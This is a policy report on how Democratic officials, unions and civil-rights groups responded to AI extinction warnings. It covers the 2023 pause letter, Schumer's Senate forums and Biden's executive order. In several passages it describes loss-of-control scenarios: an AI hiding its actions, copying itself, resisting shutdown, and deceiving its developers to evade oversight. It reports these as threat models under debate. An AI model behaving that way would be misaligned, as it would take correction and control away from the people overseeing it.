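# How Democratic officials and progressive voters have received AI extinction warnings

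## The warnings and the Democratic coalition that heard them

An extinction warning is a public claim that artificial intelligence could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. Philosophers and computer scientists had made such claims for years, mostly to one another. The claims reached U.S. national politics in 2023 because some of the field's best-known researchers and the heads of companies building the most capable systems publicly endorsed them.

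Democrats then held the presidency and the Senate, and they already had a position on AI. It dealt with present harms, such as biased decisions, false arrests, surveillance and the wrongful denial of benefits. Much of the Democratic coalition had helped form that position. The coalition includes the party's officials and voters, as well as allied unions, civil-rights groups and progressive organizations. Its members had different reasons to welcome or resent a shift in focus to extinction.

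### What the warnings claim

Experts generally worry about two routes to catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In the first, a terrorist group or hostile government uses a capable model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to help attack a country's critical infrastructure. In the second, people lose control of AI, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it.

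In the usual account of lost control, developers train a system whose goals turn out to differ from theirs. The system then becomes good enough at planning and computer security to hide its actions, copy itself onto other machines and resist a shutdown. Many versions add recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, the successor does the same, and the process moves too fast for anyone to inspect. The result would be superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in most kinds of intellectual work.

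The two routes suggest different policies. Governments have long experience of screening, deterring and punishing people who use weapons. But there is no user to deter if the danger is a system that nobody can stop, so people who fear that outcome tend to want controls on building such a system.

People in the field use the term p(doom) for their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster. The estimates that Axios collected vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and a sceptic, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess." People also mean different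 things by doom. Some mean the death of everyone, others the collapse of civilization or a loss of control that leaves survivors.

Politically, the exact probability matters less than whether it is negligible. A senator who puts the risk at 10% has much the same reason to act as one who puts it at 25%, while a senator who shares LeCun's view can reasonably put other issues first. The warnings concern future systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the AI of its time could not cause humanity to lose control, though Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting on their own in harmful ways.

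### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The warnings entered politics through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

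The letter centers on four questions, of which the first is about propaganda, the second about jobs, and the last about loss of control. The signers added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," an objection that a union president could also have made. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signers included the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Andrew Yang, a 2020 Democratic presidential candidate who now co-chaired the Forward Party. It included no member of Congress. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures.

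In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the government would regulate AI as the signers wished. Jean-Pierre replied that the Biden administration had "addressed directly" a number of these challenges in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and that a comprehensive process was under way. Doocy then read out a prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and thanked him for the drama.

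The prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how advanced AI might go wrong. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the problem and wanted a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide." The laughter suggests how strange the claim sounded in that room in early 2023, but it is weak evidence of policy, since Jean-Pierre also said, when Doocy pressed, that the administration was taking the matter very seriously.

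Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the chief executives of three companies racing to build the technology. The signatories also included people Democrats knew from other causes: the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, the climate writer Bill McKibben, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles County.

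The May statement proposes no policy and doesn't mention propaganda or jobs. A politician could read the March letter as a complaint about technology companies and dismiss its ending as science fiction, but could not read the May statement that way. Its sponsors tried to preempt the charge that they were ignoring present harms. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world were already experiencing from AI. The Center also noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

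National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said the government took the issue "extremely seriously," Fox News reported. On 1 June, Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met with eight leading AI scientists, some of whom were "very worried" that AI could overtake human thinking and planning, according to the Washington Examiner. He did not say in those remarks whether he shared their worry.

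### What Democrats already had

The document Jean-Pierre pointed to was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which the administration had released the previous October. It has five principles:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy it or to withdraw it.
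- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Automated systems should not treat people worse without justification because of race, sex, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
- Data privacy. People should have a say in how others use data about them, and should be free from unchecked surveillance.
- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
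- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a mistake.

The last two are close to what lawyers call due process. The office's examples were specific harms that had already happened. A sepsis prediction model installed in hundreds of hospitals performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. A program for deploying police repeatedly sent them to the same neighborhoods, including some without the highest crime rates, because it learned from earlier arrests there. Cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses.

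The Blueprint and the pause letter also cover different systems. The Blueprint covers any automated system that could affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical services such as health care and credit. This includes a crude scoring formula that a landlord uses to screen tenants. The pause letter covers systems above a certain level of capability, however they are used. It would not have covered most of the tools behind the Blueprint's examples, and the Blueprint does not clearly cover a powerful model still in the laboratory. The Blueprint's principle on safe and effective systems comes closest to the letter, since it includes testing before release and the option of not releasing a system. None of the Blueprint's five principles deals with an AI system that people can no longer stop. The Blueprint was also nonbinding, and its disclaimer describes it as a white paper that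 "does not constitute U.S. government policy."

Its political weight came from the people and groups consulted on it. In *Listening to the American People*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described a year of consultation that included six public panels on subjects such as criminal justice, health care and social welfare. Its partners for the panels included the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The office also heard from public defenders, academics, the Teamsters union, civil-rights organizations including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Color of Change, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. One panelist, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that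 the pause letter cites as evidence for its own case.

Business groups were less satisfied. In *U.S. Chamber Submits FOIA Requests to Force AI Bill of Rights Transparency* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the government had drafted the document "without transparency." The office lists the Chamber's technology center as a participant, so officials had not refused to hear from the Chamber entirely.

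The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022) quoted praise for the Blueprint from Senator Michael Bennet, two Democratic House committee chairs, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said the Blueprint was probably the signature document of Biden's approach to regulating algorithms. The coalition therefore had a text on AI that its members had worked on and liked five months before the pause letter.

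### Who stood to gain or lose

Catastrophic framing, which presents AI policy mainly as protection against mass death or loss of control, would have made that text marginal. Motives are hard to document, but the interests of each part of the coalition are fairly clear.

Democratic leaders in Congress needed Republican votes to pass any law. Republican support is easier to win for protection against bioweapons or runaway AI than for a law against algorithmic discrimination, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, included both subjects in the forums he held later in 2023. Whichever way the leaders leaned, they offended somebody. By January 2026 the party was split between a populist message about workers and a friendlier one about innovation, Axios reported in *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), and advocacy groups were attacking Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, over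 a new AI commission whose leaders they considered too close to the large technology companies.

The attraction for the Biden White House was partly legal. A president has strong powers over national security and weaker ones over how a private firm scores job applicants. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI reflected this difference. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, Mark MacCarthy observed that the order used a defense statute to make companies report safety tests but relied on voluntary measures for nearly everything else. This put the administration's promise of racial equity at risk of becoming optional.

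California Democrats govern the state where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe fall on those companies, which pay taxes, employ constituents and fund campaigns. But a California law can set the terms for the whole industry, which gives an ambitious state legislator a reason to write one. Governors elsewhere also had investment to protect. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania promised to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy," and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan celebrated an OpenAI data-center project with 2,500 union construction jobs, as Axios reported in *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025).

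Those construction jobs divide the unions. The building trades want data centers, and a halt to AI development would mean less work for their members. Other unions see AI mainly as a tool that employers use against workers. At a convention in June 2026, union leaders denounced workplace "bossware," data harvesting and discriminatory algorithms, and delegates told elected officials to choose between Big Tech and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reports that three months earlier the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sponsored a Washington meeting on how to resist displacement by AI, in the same week as a rival event that received money from OpenAI and Google. The risk of extinction gives these unions a reason to slow the companies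 down but nothing to bargain over.

Civil-rights groups had the most to lose from the extinction warnings. They had spent years getting biased algorithms onto the federal agenda, and the warnings brought in new experts, many of them from the companies the groups wanted to restrain. The groups could benefit indirectly, because testing rules that lawmakers wrote to prevent catastrophe might also catch some discrimination.

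The wing around Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, was already at odds with the owners of the technology. A warning from inside the companies helps anyone who argues that those owners should not decide alone. Axios reported in *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) that by May 2026 Sanders was proposing a moratorium on data centers, cooperation with China on AI safety and protection for displaced workers. He was also urging Democrats to refuse money from super PACs, particularly those linked to AI. The moratorium set Sanders against the building trades, and cooperation with Beijing is hard to reconcile with Shapiro's promise to beat it. When Anthropic researchers said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, Sanders took up the warning at once, according to Common Dreams.

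### Four ways to respond

Democrats have responded to AI extinction warnings by adopting them, widening them to cover other harms, setting them aside as a distraction, or rejecting them as false. One person can respond in more than one of these ways.

Adopting a warning means accepting that AI could kill everyone or escape control, and making policy on that basis. Rep. Ted Lieu did this in stages. In a January 2023 op-ed that Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2023) publicized, he said he was "freaked out" by unregulated AI, but his examples were self-driving cars and facial recognition. Four months later he signed the extinction statement. In July 2026, he and a Republican colleague proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to shut them down, as his office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu also co-chairs the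 House commission that advocacy groups criticized for its ties to Big Tech, which suggests that officials can adopt the warning without being hostile to the industry.

Rep. Ted Lieu has also widened the warning, keeping its urgency and extending it to other harms. In a talk summarized by his office, he asked Congress to act on AI that can destroy the world, AI that can kill individuals, and AI that can do many other kinds of significant harm. A wider warning can bring in allies who would not organize around extinction alone, but it can also lose its original content. Jean-Pierre's answer to the pause letter lost it. She offered the Blueprint as a response to people worried about losing control of AI, but the Blueprint has no measure against that.

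The remaining two responses are easy to confuse when an opponent quotes them. Some people set the warning aside as a distraction. They argue that talk of a future disaster draws effort away from people whom AI is hurting now, and perhaps suits companies that would rather discuss the future, but they may still think extinction quite possible. Others reject the warning as false, saying that AI cannot cause extinction or almost certainly will not. If an AI system broke out of its developers' control, that would be strong evidence against the second view. It would not by itself answer the objection that the warning is a distraction, because the civil-rights lawyer could still ask whether the laws that followed would help a client jailed on a false facial-recognition match.

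## Schumer's Senate forums and the question about probability of doom, 2023

### The May hearing and the licensing plan

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms people had already suffered, such as housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. He said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the displacement of millions of workers.

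The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records the exchange on extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about work.

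The sentence that Blumenthal quoted is about whether humanity survives, but Altman answered the question about jobs. He expected AI to automate some jobs and create better ones, and he described GPT-4 as a tool rather than a creature. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is." Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," which he said could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal moved on.

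Blumenthal suggested that the claim might be about jobs and then asked an open question, so he did not deny that AI could kill everyone. He passed over the claim to discuss a harm he already cared about, and Altman did not object.

Ten weeks later, Senator Blumenthal did raise the risk of extinction, at a hearing on 25 July with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and of a system built to resist being turned off, and added that "the dangers are not just extinction, but the loss of jobs" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). He asked the three witnesses about a superhuman AI that might decide by itself to make a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO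 & Academic Leaders*). Bengio guessed that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100.

Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, announced a legislative framework on 8 September. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline Blumenthal's office published would require companies to register with a new independent body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A license would depend on testing before release, risk management, controls on data and the reporting of harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. People could sue if an AI system violated their privacy or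 civil rights, and those facing an automated decision would get notice of it and a right to human review.

The framework combined the pause letter's focus on powerful models with the Blueprint's focus on decisions about people. It had no provision specific to extinction or loss of control, and it left unclear whether the new body could stop a company from training a model. At a hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear and repeated that his own was mass unemployment. He conceded that the framework did not directly address unemployment (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped to have a bill by the end of the year.

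### Nine forums, one of them on catastrophe

Schumer thought committee hearings were too slow for AI. In June he announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he would host with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The hosts invited executives, academics, union leaders and advocates to a discussion closed to the press and asked them for written statements. Schumer's office published the statements for the eighth forum, which could run to five pages. For the discussions themselves, outsiders depend on the guests' own accounts.

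The fullest record is by Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, which gives these subjects and guest lists:

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | AI in general | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
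| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

One of the nine forums was mainly about catastrophe, and it had about a tenth of the 165 participant seats. Schumer had already listed the subject among ten topics in his June plan, and he did not let it crowd out the others. Five forums dealt largely with what AI was doing, or could soon do, to workers, borrowers, voters, consumers and artists. Guests at those forums included the leaders of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Color of Change.

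Progressives objected more to the forums' format and guest list. Around 60% of the guests at the first forum were public figures from large technology firms, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman. More than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. Later guest lists were more mixed. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society. Unions sent 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven.

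### "Concrete and sober terms"

The eighth forum met on the morning of 6 December. The guests who took extinction most seriously were Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. Jared Kaplan came from Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry from OpenAI. The best-known sceptics were Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, Martin Casado of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Amanda Ballantyne, the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, also attended. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists a submission from Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, but none from Ballantyne or one other guest.

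The room was fuller than usual, though mostly with guests and staff. Only two senators besides the hosts came for any part of the session, the Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. Five came to the forum on national security that afternoon. Senators' schedules may explain some of the difference, but the doomsday session was plainly not a priority for Senate Democrats.

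Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, told the guests that he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and consider "what guardrails, if any," could prevent long-term harm, without causing panic. He recalled the pause letter, asked whether AI could surpass the smartest humans or help someone create a deadly new pathogen, and mentioned the push to build a system so capable that people would see it as a "digital god." He also asked everyone to drop the usual comparisons, saying that AI was not as harmless as electricity but, in most of its applications, was less inherently dangerous than nuclear power. The extinction statement, by contrast, had listed AI alongside nuclear war.

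Schumer then gave each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. One participant told Axios, in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, that the moment was "kind of surreal" and that the answers varied widely, with some people declining to give one.

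Only a few answers became public, mostly because guests repeated them to Miller. Bourgon put his p(doom) in the double digits but cared little about the exact figure. He thought the odds were unacceptable whether they were those of a coin flip or of Russian roulette. Omaar gave no number and put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question. He said doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem," because people were deciding what would happen and not just forecasting it like the weather.

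Russell's objection is a good one, and Bourgon's two answers illustrate it. In his written statement, Bourgon called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they know how to control it. That is consistent with an overall estimate well below 50% if there is a fair chance that governments will stop the developers or researchers will solve the problem first. A single number mixes the danger of the technology with a guess about what Congress and others will do. As guests reported his question, Schumer also set no time limit and did not say how bad an outcome had to be to count as doom.

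Several guests said that their p(doom) was zero, and Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with money at stake. This is one participant's account, and a hostile one. Sceptics make a similar charge against large companies, which they say talk up the danger to win rules that keep out smaller rivals. Guests told Miller that the group quickly dismissed this theory, although Ng and Casado had both put it in writing.

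### What the guests wrote

*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argues in three steps that AI could cause human extinction. Developers will probably soon make systems that outperform people at most mental work. Nobody understands how such systems work inside, because developers grow them from data instead of designing them part by part. And less intelligent beings have rarely kept control of more intelligent ones. Bourgon said the AI of 2023 posed no existential threat. He wanted a federal office to license frontier development, a registry of advanced chips, and a coalition of countries that would commit not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

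Bengio was less certain about the outcome. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that "there is a limit to how confident we can be" about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but he considered catastrophe a distinct possibility. He added that it could happen without an AI rebelling, if companies and governments gradually handed over decisions to keep up with competitors that had already done so. His main proposal was to put the burden of proof on developers, as governments do with new drugs. Developers would have to show that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training it, and a regulator would be able to shut it down.

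In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) also wanted developers to prove their systems safe, and said a system should be taken off the market for behavior such as copying itself onto other computers or defaming real people. Chatbots were already defaming people. Russell warned of risks "up to and including human extinction" but called biased decisions, disinformation and job losses serious too, and had proposed remedies for them in July. A Democrat could have supported his proposals without giving up the party's existing agenda.

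On the other side, Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, came closest to answering Schumer's question properly. Ng wrote, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction," and then estimated the probability over 100 years for one scenario:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
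2. Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. It gains the means to kill everyone, for example by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 10 million. Ng presented the calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and it is useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who puts each step at 1 in 10 gets 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The steps are also linked, because a system able to form such a plan and hide it would be harder for others to catch. The second and third figures should therefore be higher once the first step has happened. The calculation covers only a sudden takeover, not Bengio's gradual one.

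Ng's stronger argument was that Congress should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. He compared large AI models to powerful electric motors, which can drive a blender, a car or a weapon. The law regulates those products rather than the motor, and in the same way Congress should have rules for medical devices, lending software and social media. The comparison works well if the danger comes from how people use AI, but it works badly for loss of control, because a motor has no goals and cannot resist being switched off. A model that had goals or could resist being switched off would be dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone had made a product out of it, which is why Bengio wanted proof of safety before full training.

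Omaar compared fears of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and halting physics over that fear would have been a mistake. But Omaar also wrote, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, that policymakers could not know which experts were right about AGI and that AI safety research was still at an early stage. That weakens the analogy, because there is much less established science to check the fear against. She proposed an institute that would define AGI, test for it and prepare a plan in case anyone built it, a modest step that did not depend on which experts were right.

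Casado (2023) gave the bluntest dismissal in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, listing "AI doomerism" among the greatest technological risks. He argued that unsupported predictions would produce bad rules, hurt open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), protect the largest companies and help China. He also asserted, without citing evidence, that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Bourgon and Russell both told the Senate that it had not, which fits what other researchers were reporting.

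Ng and Casado both called the warnings a distraction. Ng wrote that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI, and Casado thought the fears drew attention from cybersecurity and consumer data. Many on the left made a similar complaint, but they wanted more regulation of technology companies, while Casado warned against it. Ng's position was between theirs, since he supported fairness rules for lending software and more openness from large platforms. At the forum, Okezue Bell of the nonprofit Fidutam made an argument that Democrats could use more easily. He told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into existential risks, so dealing with them early would help against both. That is plausible for disinformation, which could damage a government's ability to respond to a crisis, but it is harder to see how a fair lending algorithm would help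 anyone shut down a rogue system.

### What Schumer took from it

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, named four points he thought everyone could agree on. First, AI could bring enormous benefits but posed immediate and long-term risks. Second, competition among open-source developers could help safety if the leading companies became more open. Third, the country had to "create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom, covering both "short-term risks like bias and mis/disinformation" and the long-term risks discussed that day. Fourth, research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was "key to decreasing existential risk."

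The third point puts bias and catastrophe in one sentence, as two reasons for the same guardrails. Not ranking the two was a sensible way to hold a coalition together. But Schumer named no guardrail, leaving out licensing, the off-switch and the burden of proof, which the most worried guests considered essential. His only specific remedy for existential risk was research, which Ng could support as easily as Bengio. The point about open source conflicted with what Bengio had written, that releasing the most capable models would make loss of control more likely.

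Afterwards Schumer confirmed to Axios that he had raised p(doom) but declined to give his own estimate. He also said that some participants were less worried about catastrophic risk than he had expected. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters that the panelists were calmer than the many experts who had spoken out about the danger, while guests described a clear divide over how large it was.

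Schumer's question shows that he considered extinction a respectable subject for the Senate. People in the White House press room had laughed at the subject in March, but by December the majority leader was using researchers' jargon and expecting serious answers. In closing, he also spoke of existential risk as real enough to reduce, so he probably did not think the probability was zero.

Schumer's remarks reveal little about how high he thought the probability of doom was. He wanted to start a discussion and needed two Republicans to keep taking part, so he had good reason to ask for others' estimates without giving his own, if he had one. His remarks that day suggest that he ranked catastrophe below competition with China. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, he called national security "one of the most critical and urgent areas of AI" and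 described the doomsday session without any such emphasis.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 under the title *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The 31-page report called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and made few calls for explicit guardrails, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*. The hosts mostly asked Senate committees to examine how existing rules applied to AI and to consider broader legislation, such as a federal privacy law.

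The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, said they were dedicated to "minimizing the risks of AI in the near and long term." The introduction to the U.S. Senate's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) begins its list of potential risks with changes to the workforce, the harm that Blumenthal had raised with Altman a year earlier. After nine forums and more than 150 experts, the hosts had kept long-term risk on the agenda but had not responded to the warnings by demanding that developers prove their systems safe.

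IBM's chief executive praised the document, but the response was mostly disappointment and condemnation, Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported the next day in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Critics objected to its focus on innovation and lack of detail, according to Frazier (2024) in *The Road to Regulating AI*. Those were natural complaints for progressives who had wanted enforceable protections and distrusted the closed meetings from the start.

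The people most worried about extinction were unhappy with the roadmap too. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, complained in its *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* that companies were still racing to build riskier systems "without meaningful guardrails or oversight," even though their own leaders had said that future AI could cause human extinction. A month later, the group published proposals for turning the roadmap into law in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024).

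Another group of senators had been more specific about catastrophe. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats, joined the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran in proposing federal oversight of only the largest and most advanced models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a summary from Reed's office, describes safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks but does not list loss of control.

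Schumer said in November 2023 that legislation was months away, not years. The forums' hosts left most of the drafting to the committees, and National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* expressed doubt that a law was close. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law that licensed frontier developers or required them to show that their models were safe.

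## Biden's executive order and Harris's wider meaning of "existential", 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, while the Senate was still holding its forums on AI, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ran to more than 100 pages and assigned tasks to most of the cabinet. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power, which explains much of what Biden did and did not demand.

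The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with a list of harms, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and risks to national security. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Most of its provisions against catastrophe are in section 4, the longest section according to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024).

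### What companies had to report

Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The term covers general-purpose models, including those with built-in safeguards, that have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

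The companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the finished models, and explain how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for such tests, they had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation."

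Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so the order used computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold;
- any computing cluster in a single data center, with very fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

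A cluster at the third threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the first, general threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training is less efficient and would take closer to a month. Probably no model on sale when Biden signed the order had used enough computation to reach the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Biden invoked it to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," which stretches a law about supplies to cover safety. The statute is a reasonable basis for collecting information but a weaker one for forbidding a company to train a model. Biden did not try to forbid training, and a company with alarming test results could continue after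 reporting them. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licenses a month earlier, and Bengio would soon ask the Senate to make developers prove their systems safe.

The order's definition of a dual-use model includes loss of control. One of its three examples of a serious risk is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." This could describe a person who uses AI to dodge a regulator, since the other two examples, weapons and cyberattacks, are about people misusing a model. But it also fits a model that deceives its own developers, and the order's request for test results on self-replication supports that reading. Hiding from people and copying itself are two of the main steps in the usual story of an AI that escapes. So the White House took that story seriously enough to ask companies about it, seven months after reporters and the press secretary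 laughed at a prediction that everyone would die.

The order did more about biological weapons. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models that posed this risk. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. White House science officials had to write a framework for how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen without a new law, and the screening would also help against terrorists who had never used AI.

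### Workers, tenants and the government's own software

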